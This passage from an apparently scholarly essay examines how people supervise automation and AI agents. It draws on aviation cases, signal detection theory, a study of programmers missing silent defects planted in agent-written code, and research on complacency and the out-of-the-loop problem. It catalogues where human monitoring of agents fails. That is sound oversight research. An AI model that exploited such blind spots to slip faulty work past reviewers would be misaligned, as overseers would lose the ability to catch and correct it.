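In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions, recording how they used the system and listening to their discussions with the instructors. With few exceptions, the crews had trouble with the basic operations only in the early sessions. Their later errors and questions were mostly about how the system worked: which modes were available, how to get out of them, what the computer would do on a descent, and when it would change mode by itself. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles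 did during a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

Sarter and Woods group these difficulties under three questions that an earlier researcher, Wiener, had found to be the most common in such cockpits. Pilots asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. All three questions are about the agent, so a pilot can know the aircraft's exact height, speed and heading and still be unable to answer any of them, as happened to the crew who failed to descend.

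The two studies have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Only about 15 per cent of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those with a story to tell may have been the most likely to reply, so the counts don't measure how often surprises happen. There were only ten simulator crews, and they were still in training. But experienced pilots and trainees had much the same troubles. Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots also suggests that experience does not remove the problem. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent that there were modes and features they did not understand.

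Sarter and Woods blame weak feedback from the cockpit displays, which scattered information about the computer's state over several screens and panels, and the pilots' incomplete understanding of how the modes affected each other. They also found that the hardest part was often moving between levels of automation, such as from a programmed descent to a dialled-in heading and back, rather than taking over by hand. These changes tend to come during climb and descent, when pilots are busiest.

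None of this gives an error rate for people who supervise current AI agents. The pilots' task was easier in that the flight management system had a fixed set of modes, and a patient pilot could in principle have learned them all. Nobody can list every intermediate goal the cooling agent might set itself. Unlike the pilots, however, the agent's supervisor can ask what it is working towards, though the answer may be wrong. The example of the outdated cruise altitude probably carries over most directly. If the cooling agent is still saving electricity on Sunday because of a Friday instruction that no longer matters, the supervisor cannot tell this from the thermometer.

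### The unmarked edge of competence

The autopilot on Flight 006 reached a measurable limit, the number of degrees it could turn the wheel. An agent can also reach the limit of its relevant knowledge, which no instrument measures. The cooling plant's expert system scored three possible faults. If the real cause were a leak and the program had no rule for leaks, it might still return the same three scores, and the operator could not tell from them that the true cause was missing.

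Woods raised this problem in 1985. He described such programs as "at best only usually correct" and asked how much expertise a person needs to recognise a wrong answer or a situation beyond the machine's capabilities. He had no answer, and said very little was known about how well people do this. A modern agent is not confined to three possible faults, so it might well suggest the leak. But it can also produce a fluent diagnosis and a sensible-looking plan for a situation unlike any it has handled, so the supervisor faces the same difficulty.

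Supervisors also cannot easily see the limits of their own understanding. Sarter and Woods suggest that weak feedback and gaps in a pilot's knowledge may show up only in difficult or unusual situations, citing Roth, Bennett and Woods's *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987). In ordinary flying, pilots can stick to the few modes they know well and work around the rest, so they have little reason to learn more. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a device, especially one that shows little of what it is doing. Three pilots in the survey said that after a partial failure of the flight management system they could not tell which parts of it were still working. Three reports are very few, but partial failures are presumably rare, and a pilot most needs this knowledge when one happens.

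Operators may not take over from automation even when they can see a sign that it is wrong. The NTSB report on Flight 006 cites two earlier accidents, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, in which airliners ran off the end of the runway. In both, the crew kept using the automatic throttle during the approach although it was holding a speed well above the one they had entered, and the airspeed indicator showed the error. These accidents belong in the top right of the table, at least for speed control, because the automation was wrong and the aircraft could have flown at the right speed. The investigators thought these cases showed that crews were reluctant to disconnect an automatic system and take over.

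### Would a reliable enough agent still need supervision?

There is some merit in the objection that these cases all show poor automation, and that an agent that is right often enough should be left alone. Nobody checks each movement of the cooling valve, and an operator who did would have no time for anything else. People who step in can also do harm. The NTSB thought that the captain of Flight 006 had most probably made matters worse after he disconnected the autopilot.

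It is hard to know whether the agent is reliable enough, and under which conditions. Suppose the cooling agent has a chance *p* of making a serious mistake on any one weekend. Its chance of getting through *n* similar weekends without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 clean weekends, or nearly six years, the plant's managers can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 1 per cent. If the river flooded on only three of those weekends, however, the failure rate during floods could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the same level of confidence. If the river never flooded, the record puts no limit on how often the agent would fail in a flood.

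To fill the gap, engineers can simulate a flood, or argue that a flood is much like heavy silt, which the agent has handled many times. This kind of argument can be very strong for a fixed controller, because an engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do. It is weaker for an agent whose behaviour can't be worked out from a set of rules, because it is hard to know which differences between a flood and heavy silt will affect that behaviour. Simulations also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate, and Rasmussen expected control rooms to need people for precisely the conditions that nobody had thought of.

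Much of a good record may also be due to the supervisors. The aircraft that flew as Flight 006 had lost thrust on the same engine on two earlier flights in the same week. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely. Those flights cannot show how the automation would have managed without the crews. Similarly, if the plant's operator corrected the cooling agent on twenty of its 300 clean weekends, the managers would learn little from the record about what would happen without an operator. An update to the agent's model weakens the record further, because some of the evidence then concerns a system no longer in use.

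The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, makes a broader version of this argument in its guidance *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). It warns that artificial intelligence and machine learning will bring new uncertainties that may reduce people's control. It adds that attempts to remove human operators may make them more important, because people can adapt in ways that automation cannot. The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, and it offers this as a principle rather than a measurement. A sufficiently adaptable agent would weaken the claim about adaptability, but people would still need a way to establish its reliability in advance.

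The objection is strongest when an agent has a narrow job and the plant can keep it within conditions where it has a long record. The managers might let it run the cooling alone while the river is below a certain level, and have it call the operator when the water rises above that. The operator could then safely watch it much less on an ordinary weekend. But someone still has to choose the level, make sure the call gets through, and notice conditions this rule doesn't cover, such as a chemical spill upstream while the river is low.

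## How does a supervisor tell a sound machine decision from an unsound one?

Suppose the river rises on Saturday night and the cooling agent calls the operator with a proposal to cut production by a third until morning. The operator has ten minutes to approve or reject it. A programmer who gets finished code from an agent faces much the same choice. Either can approve something bad or reject something good, and a supervisor who tries harder to avoid one mistake will usually make more of the other.

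### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how a supervisor decides whether to accept or reject a machine's proposal. It assumes that the supervisor weighs the evidence that a proposal is bad and forms some level of suspicion. Bad proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but some good proposals look more suspicious than some bad ones. The supervisor rejects any proposal that arouses more suspicion than a cut-off, called the criterion, which the supervisor can move at will. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor's suspicion separates bad proposals from good ones, and a supervisor can't increase it just by deciding to be stricter.

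Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of bad proposals that the supervisor rejects, and F is the share of good proposals that the supervisor rejects. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the supervisor's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad proposals. A supervisor with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 5 is almost always right.

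In an invented example, an agent sends 1,000 proposals a year, 50 of them bad, to a supervisor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The supervisor's suspicion averages 0 for good proposals and 2 for bad ones, and the supervisor rejects any proposal whose suspicion is above a set criterion. To catch 80 per cent of the bad proposals, the criterion has to be 1.16, which is 0.84 below the bad average. About 12 per cent of good proposals also lie above 1.16, so the supervisor catches 40 bad proposals and rejects 117 good ones. A second supervisor with the same sensitivity is willing to reject only 1 per cent of good proposals, so sets the criterion at 2.33 and catches only 37 per cent of the bad ones.

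| Criterion | Bad proposals in 1,000 | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 50 | 40 | 117 | 25% |
| 1.16 | 5 | 4 | 123 | 3% |
| 2.33 | 50 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 2.33 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 16% |

The two supervisors are equally good at telling good proposals from bad ones, but the stricter one rejects more of both. A manager would misjudge them by counting only the bad proposals caught, which makes the stricter supervisor look much better, or only the needless rejections, which makes the stricter supervisor look much worse.

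The table also shows that if the agent improves until only 5 proposals in 1,000 are bad, the stricter supervisor still rejects about 120 good ones, because that number depends on how many good proposals there are. The supervisor now rejects 31 good proposals for each bad one caught, up from 3. Checking is still worthwhile if a bad proposal does more than 31 times as much damage as a needless rejection, which could well be true for a chemical plant but probably isn't for a meeting schedule.

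A supervisor trying only to minimize the number of mistakes with the better agent would approve almost everything and catch only about 1 bad proposal in 20. A low catch rate therefore does not by itself show that a supervisor is careless. It may be a reasonable response to an agent that is nearly always right, at least if the supervisor has judged the stakes correctly.

Only greater sensitivity (d′) reduces both the number of bad proposals accepted and the number of good ones rejected. With a d′ of 3, a supervisor can catch the same 40 of 50 bad proposals while rejecting 15 good ones instead of 117. More time, better knowledge of the plant, or an instrument that does not depend on the agent might improve sensitivity.

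These figures treat every proposal as either good or bad. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) explains that standard signal detection theory divides the world into two categories that do not overlap. A plan to cut production by a third might be safe but wasteful, so someone has to decide how much waste makes it a bad plan before anyone can measure how well operators judge such plans.

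Woods proposed using signal detection to study how people filter a machine's solutions. He wondered whether people could rely on cues such as an answer that looks odd for that kind of problem, or past experience of the machine doing badly in a certain situation. Both cues are probably weaker with current agents, because their answers rarely look odd and an update can make past experience out of date. Supervisors can also solve the problem themselves and compare answers, but this takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

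### Two decision-makers in series

The supervisor is often not the first to judge a proposal, since a program may already have screened it or the agent may have checked its own work. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a similar arrangement, in which an automatic monitor watches a process and alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. The monitor and the person each apply a criterion to partly the same noisy data, so they will tend to make some of the same mistakes.

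Sorkin and Woods found that the monitor's best criterion when it works alone is not its best when a person acts on its alarms. Suppose a program with a d′ of 2 screens the 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. With its criterion halfway between the two averages, it flags 42 bad proposals and 151 good ones. If the supervisor has time to examine only 50 of these 193, about 11 of the 50 will be bad. With a stricter criterion of 2, the program flags only 25 bad proposals and 22 good ones, but the supervisor can examine all 47. The supervisor then sees 25 bad proposals instead of about 11, even though the program misses more. A supervisor with time to examine 200 proposals would do better with the original criterion.

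Robinson and Sorkin added a rule for the person in 1985, which Bartlett and McCarley call the contingent criterion model. The supervisor uses a lower criterion for proposals that the machine has flagged and a higher one for the rest. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is the point at which the supervisor's own evidence favours "bad" over "good" by a factor of

β = (1 − p) / p

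where p is the chance that the proposal is bad, given the machine's verdict. With the screening program at its halfway setting, a flag raises that chance from 5 per cent to 22, so the supervisor should reject a flagged proposal when the evidence against it is stronger than about 3.6 to 1. For an unflagged proposal, with a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the figure is about 100 to 1. If the supervisor also has a d′ of 2 and draws on independent evidence, the two together make about 30 mistakes in 1,000 proposals. Either of them alone would make at least 40. In principle, then, the pair can do better than both of its members.

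This advantage depends on the machine's bias as well as its sensitivity. Woods reported that the value of a machine's evidence "degrades rapidly" if the machine is biased for or against a verdict, even if it is a sensitive detector by itself. Suppose cautious designers set the screening program's criterion at −1, well below the average good proposal. It flags almost all the bad proposals but also 84 per cent of the good ones. A flag then raises the chance that a proposal is bad from 5 per cent to only 5.9 per cent, so the supervisor learns almost nothing from it. The program's d′ is still 2, but by Sheridan's measure, in bits, its verdicts carry about 85 per cent less information than they did at the halfway setting.

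A proposal that the program does not flag is almost certainly good, but the program leaves only 15 per cent of proposals unflagged. If a program rarely flags proposals, a flag is strong evidence that the proposal is bad, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is good.

If an agent reports success after nearly every task, the supervisor learns little from the reports because they accompany good and bad work alike. The same problem arises with a program that hardly ever raises a flag. If the agent reported doubts about one task in twenty, and those tasks were often the faulty ones, the supervisor would learn far more from the doubts than from the routine reports of success.

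People do not use even an accurate, unbiased aid as well as they could. Bartlett and McCarley asked volunteers to judge whether images of thousands of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was only 52 to 48, and in some trials the volunteers also received the answer of an automatic aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the volunteers' results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Performance came closest to the two least efficient models, and it was about the same whether the aid gave only its answer or also indicated how strong its evidence was.

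One inefficient strategy they describe is to toss a coin whenever person and machine disagree. A person who is right 84 per cent of the time and has an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time could in theory reach about 96 per cent by combining the evidence ideally. Tossing a coin would bring that person to only 89 per cent, which is worse than copying the aid every time. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an abstract on similar experiments, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did, and attributes the poor results with the aid to people disregarding it.

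### How a suggestion affects the search for alternatives

The volunteers could see the dots, and the aid's answer did not change what was on the screen. In more complicated work, a machine's proposal can change which evidence a person looks for. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied this with 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather on a computerised map.

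Thirty pilots worked through the same four cases with access to the same weather data. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as each case began, though they could still ask for others or sketch their own.

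In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route, and all 30 pilots decided to pass north of it. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 chose its northern route, compared with 2 of the 10 who only sketched. Six of the sketchers chose a path further from the storm. Four of them had also worked out routes on both sides of it, which none of the other 20 did.

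Layton and colleagues traced the difference to the point on the map where the aircraft could start turning south past the storm. Pilots who drew the route one leg at a time had to zoom in there to choose the next leg, so they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others judged the whole route on a map of the entire country and thought it looked fine. The computer's route was reasonable, so their narrower search did no harm in this case.

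The third case was designed so that the computer would give a poor suggestion. The computer treated the forecast as certain and automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for routes and one of the ten who sketched their own. The researchers expected this order, but the groups were small. If the computer's involvement had made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between one and four pilots would still appear about 30 per cent of the time.

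Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not simply accepted the first route on the screen. Several drew the better route, to the west, but rejected it because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes. They then went back to the computer's route, with no sign that they had considered how uncertain the weather around it was. They seem to have judged their own route more strictly than the computer's. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a description because it does not explain which evidence the pilots missed or why.

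The computer's suggestions also helped. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. With the computer's help, 19 of the other 20 pilots took the better route north. In the third case, one sketcher chose the poor route without any suggestion, so making people do the planning does not guarantee a good plan.

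In a later paper on the same problem, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person in the loop as the usual "safety valve" for software that fails in situations its designers did not foresee. The pilots could act as a safety valve only if they thought to question the forecast, and the computer's suggestion may have made them less likely to question it.

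### Silent defects in an agent's code

Programming allows a more direct test, because researchers can plant a known defect and see whether the supervisor removes it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, while others had realised how little they were checking only after something went wrong. The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

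Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions for jobs such as billing members or merging timetables. Two were correct. Two had visible failures, meaning they failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had silent defects, meaning they passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

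They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it would have been a poor guide to which work needed a second look.

The defects varied greatly in difficulty. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved this defect. Only 1 of 12 resolved the one in the timetable task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

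Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of what participants typed, ran and opened to work out where each attempt failed.

| What happened in the 43 missed cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
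| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Choosing the right thing to test mattered most. In the first three rows, which make up 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Judging the evidence they had more strictly would not have helped, because it all looked good. When participants did produce revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

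That choice probably depends on knowledge of the work. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they must have spent some of that extra time fixing it.

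Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then resolved 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They chose their checks better and read the results more accurately, though they did not check more often. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely get such prompt and complete feedback on what they have missed, so the improvement may not carry over.

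A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people and the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Across the whole experiment, participants resolved about two in five silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right.

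The overall catch rate may also be different in ordinary work. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than users of a good agent would. But they had little to lose, and some said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The paper does not report how often participants rejected or damaged correct code, so readers cannot calculate their d′ or distinguish a participant who distrusted everything from one with good judgement.

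### Do a person and a machine together beat the better of the two?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims of AI oversight, each harder than the one before: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which person and machine do better together than either would alone. To achieve synergy, the supervisor has to correct the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

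The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. Working together also tended to improve on the person's performance when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI's performance when the AI was better.

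This pattern makes sense in terms of signal detection. A person who judges better than the machine can probably recognise more of its mistakes, whereas a person who judges worse will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one when overruling it. But averages can hide opposite effects on different people. In a study of breast-cancer screening, Povyakalo and colleagues found that a program that marked suspicious areas on the images helped the less discriminating readers and hindered the more discriminating ones.

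The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the machines in them answered a single question at a time. Studies from 2026 have begun to cover people reviewing the output of agents or language models, but they mostly measure whether people notice errors. Dissanayake and colleagues cite one such study, in which Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers had trouble telling correct AI-generated code checks from incorrect ones but remained confident in their judgements.

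In the silent-defect experiment, participants removed 28 of the 71 silent defects that the agent alone would have delivered, so on those tasks the pair did better than the machine. Nobody wrote the functions without an agent, so the experiment provides no comparison between the pair and a person working alone. The beginners might have written worse code by themselves, or none at all.

Beating the better partner may also be the wrong test for a safeguard. The supervisor in the earlier example who caught 40 bad proposals and rejected 117 good ones made 127 mistakes, counting the 10 bad proposals that got through. Approving everything would have led to only 50, so judged by accuracy, the supervisor made things worse. But if each bad proposal could ruin a batch of chemicals and each needless rejection wasted only ten minutes, the plant would still be much better off with the supervisor. Most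 accuracy scores count both kinds of mistake equally, so a low score for the combination is a stronger argument against human review of routine decisions than of dangerous ones.

However, the seriousness of possible errors justifies the supervisor's role only if the supervisor catches a fair share of the dangerous ones. Someone who approves nearly everything cannot use this defence. Similarly, the users of Woods's imagined consultant may end up always rejecting its answer or never daring to. In either case, their judgement has no effect on which proposals go through.

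### What explanations do for detection

If supervisors miss errors because they lack evidence, having the agent explain its decision might help. Gaube and colleagues include explanations and information about the machine's uncertainty among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight. Woods was more doubtful about the explanations given by expert systems in the 1980s. These usually justified the system's answer, and designers hoped they would help users accept it. He asked whether different types and depths of explanation would help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

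Later experiments give him some support. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people three kinds of task and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

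An explanation with this effect changes the supervisor's criterion but not their sensitivity. In the example of 1,000 proposals, a supervisor who catches 40 of the 50 bad ones could end up catching 19. Needless rejections would fall from 117 to about 10, work would go faster, and the supervisor would probably report greater trust in the agent. The managers might well count the explanations a success unless someone planted a few bad proposals to test whether the supervisor caught them.

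To improve detection, an explanation has to give the supervisor something to check whose result will differ between good and bad proposals. If the cooling agent reports that it ruled out the pump because the pressure was steady at 4 bar all evening, the operator can look at the gauge. A report that silt is the most likely cause because similar plants often have this problem is plausible but gives the operator nothing to check. In the billing task, a statement that no test had included a refund would have shown the participant what to try, whereas a general assurance that the code handled refunds correctly would have been useless.

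Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests. This can be sensible, but the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. An agent that has read "refund" as "cancellation" could easily write a test in which refunds change nothing, and its code would pass. The participant would then have to read the test closely enough to notice that it expects the wrong balance.

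## How well do people keep watch, and stay able to take over?

The pilots who rerouted aircraft and the programmers who reviewed an agent's code knew they had a decision to make, but a supervisor often gets no cue that one is needed. Suppose the cooling agent has run the plant for sixty weekends without trouble, and on the sixty-first it mistakes a failing pump for silt. Nothing prompts the operator to check, and after so many good weekends the operator may see no need to.

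### Three ways to miss a failing pump

In the third hour of watching a steady needle, the operator may look straight at the pressure gauge and still miss a small drop. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they catch. The decrement affects people who look for network intrusions, drive semi-automated trains or monitor industrial processes. It also affects guards watching empty car parks, so it does not depend on trusting a machine. In signal detection terms, the watcher may become less sensitive, or may start to demand more evidence because a fault seems unlikely after hours without one.

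An alert, rested operator can also miss the drop if they are doing paperwork instead of looking at the gauge. This is complacency if the operator checks less often than the agent's actual error rate and the stakes warrant, and it can start in the first minute of a shift.

In the third case, an alarm sounds and the operator responds at once, but doesn't know which exchanger is in use, why production is down or what the agent has already tried. The operator is out of the loop and has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful.

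Infrequent checking, like a low catch rate, can be reasonable. Suppose a programmer needs 20 seconds to read each command that a coding agent wants to run. One command in 5,000 is dangerous, careful reading catches 80 per cent of those, and each one that gets through takes 40 hours to repair. Reading then saves an average of 23 seconds of repair time per command, slightly more than the time it takes. If the repair took only ten minutes, reading would save about a tenth of a second per command, so skipping it would be sensible. The hard part of this calculation is knowing how often commands are dangerous.

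### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments on complacency used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Each person did four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments.

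In that experiment, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a program monitored four dials and corrected most of the faults on them. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press the right key.

For some participants the program caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, for others it caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. All the participants did about equally well in the first block. After that, those with the alternating program did better, and from the fifth block onwards they caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the program missed. Those with a steady program continued to miss many more. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the program off. The people who had worked with a steady program then improved, but they still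 did less well than those who had worked with the alternating one.

People whose steady program caught 9 faults, missing nearly half, did not watch it significantly better than people whose program caught 14 and missed one in eight. The researchers had predicted that steadiness would matter, because people form a fixed opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. Everyone did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the participants with a steady program were not putting their spare attention into those tasks.

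In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also report that when people had only the dials to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the program was. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on how people divided their attention between tasks. This matters for agents because people usually hand work to an agent to free themselves to do something else.

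A poor watcher does little visible harm while the automation is working. If a program catches a share *r* of the faults, and the person catches a share *h* of those it misses, together they catch

r + (1 − r)h

If a program catches 87.5 per cent of faults, a person who catches 40 per cent of the faults it misses brings the total to 92.5 per cent, and a person who catches 80 per cent of them brings it to 97.5 per cent. A manager might not notice the difference. When the program stops working, the first person catches 40 per cent of all faults and the second catches 80 per cent.

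The experiment differs from supervising a modern agent. Participants were told to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, but also to watch for faults the program missed, so the instructions probably caused some of the neglect. They don't explain the gap between the groups, however, because all the groups had the same instructions. Even the better program missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas a good agent might go weeks without a serious mistake. People often detect a machine's first failure poorly and later ones better, so tests with dozens of failures may make supervisors look more alert than they would be at work.

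Agents are rarely steady, since they do some jobs much better than others and can change with each update. But they may look steady to supervisors who can't see their quality vary, and then the variation may not keep those supervisors alert as these results would suggest. A participant could see a pointer in the wrong place, whereas the silent defects in an agent's code passed every automatic check.

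### Out of the loop

Researchers usually describe the out-of-the-loop problem as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem with a navigation task in which an expert system took a larger or smaller part in the decisions. The system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

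People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. A later analysis ranked the conditions from least to most automated and found a rank correlation of −0.84 between automation and situation awareness, and the same correlation between automation and performance after the failure. A correlation of −1 would mean that every step towards more automation made things worse. People who had kept an intermediate share of control did better than those who had handed over the whole decision.

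Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People can accept an answer without taking in the facts they would need to work it out themselves. The pilots who drew their own routes around the thunderstorm, for example, noticed how close they would pass to it because they had to choose each leg. A better display may not give a supervisor the same knowledge, because the pilots gained it by doing the work.

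A short spell out of the loop can be harmless, at least in simple tasks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults controlled three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer run one of them for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained loss of performance when participants returned to manual control. Keeping a target centred depends mostly on what is on the screen at that moment, and the participants had practised by hand only ten minutes earlier. Someone who takes over the cooling plant on Sunday, by contrast, needs to know what has happened since Friday. The researchers said longer spells of automation still needed testing.

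### Does more automation always mean a worse recovery?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether the problem grows with the degree of automation. The degree is higher if a machine operates at a higher level within a stage of the work, or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result in a 2020 article, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines performed better together and people's workload fell, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, performance was worse, and people had less situation awareness. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

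The evidence that more automation improves performance in normal running was stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal running and −0.34 after a failure. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure. Performance got worse with more automation in five of them, showed no trend in two and showed a slight trend the other way in two. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would have put the results for failure performance and situation awareness just outside the usual 5 per cent threshold.

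The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing the action. The expert system that ranks possible faults for the operator is near that boundary, and the cooling agent is well past it.

Most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). A computerised procedure system gave the crews different amounts of help, from none to a high degree of automation. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures about equally well in all conditions.

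Wickens and colleagues raised five objections, including that the experiment did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews. Without the routine measure, it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal running and performance during a failure. With eight crews, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the average difference is somewhat larger than its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance.

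They also doubted the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews also answered after the scenario had ended, when they might have worked out what had happened. This objection seems sound, and it weakens the finding that most directly contradicted the lumberjack effect.

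Wickens and colleagues' objection to the kind of failure is less convincing. A valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system kept working, and they wanted a test in which the system itself broke down or gave bad advice. That would match the laboratory experiments better, but in real accidents automation often works as designed but on bad information from a failed sensor or other equipment. A supervisor has to cope with such failures whether or not they fit the definition.

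The crews also reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more. They have a point, because experienced operators may sense that their margin for error is shrinking before they make a mistake, but people can also dislike a system that does them no harm.

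Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In an earlier exchange with the engineer David Kaber, they had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are "essentially unpredictable". They preferred to build up design principles from studies of such systems rather than predict performance from a scale of automation. But if complex systems are that unpredictable, a null result from one control room is weak evidence about another.

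Wickens and colleagues accept that the lumberjack effect remains an open question in complex work, which is probably the fairest reading. The evidence does not establish that each increase in automation makes recovery from a failure worse, or by how much. A manager still has good reason to test whether operators can recover from a failure before giving an agent more to do.

These results are even harder to extend to people who use AI agents without operator training. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages of the work at once, and treats the lumberjack effect among its users as an open question. The commentary also claims that the older effects were established only in trained operators. That claim is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which Wickens and colleagues fault for its lack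 of real operators in complex settings. In some ways, laboratory volunteers resemble the new users more than licensed reactor crews do.

### One dangerous command among many

Many coding agents pause before running a command that could change or delete something, show it to the user, and run it only if the user approves. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it seems to keep a person firmly in charge.

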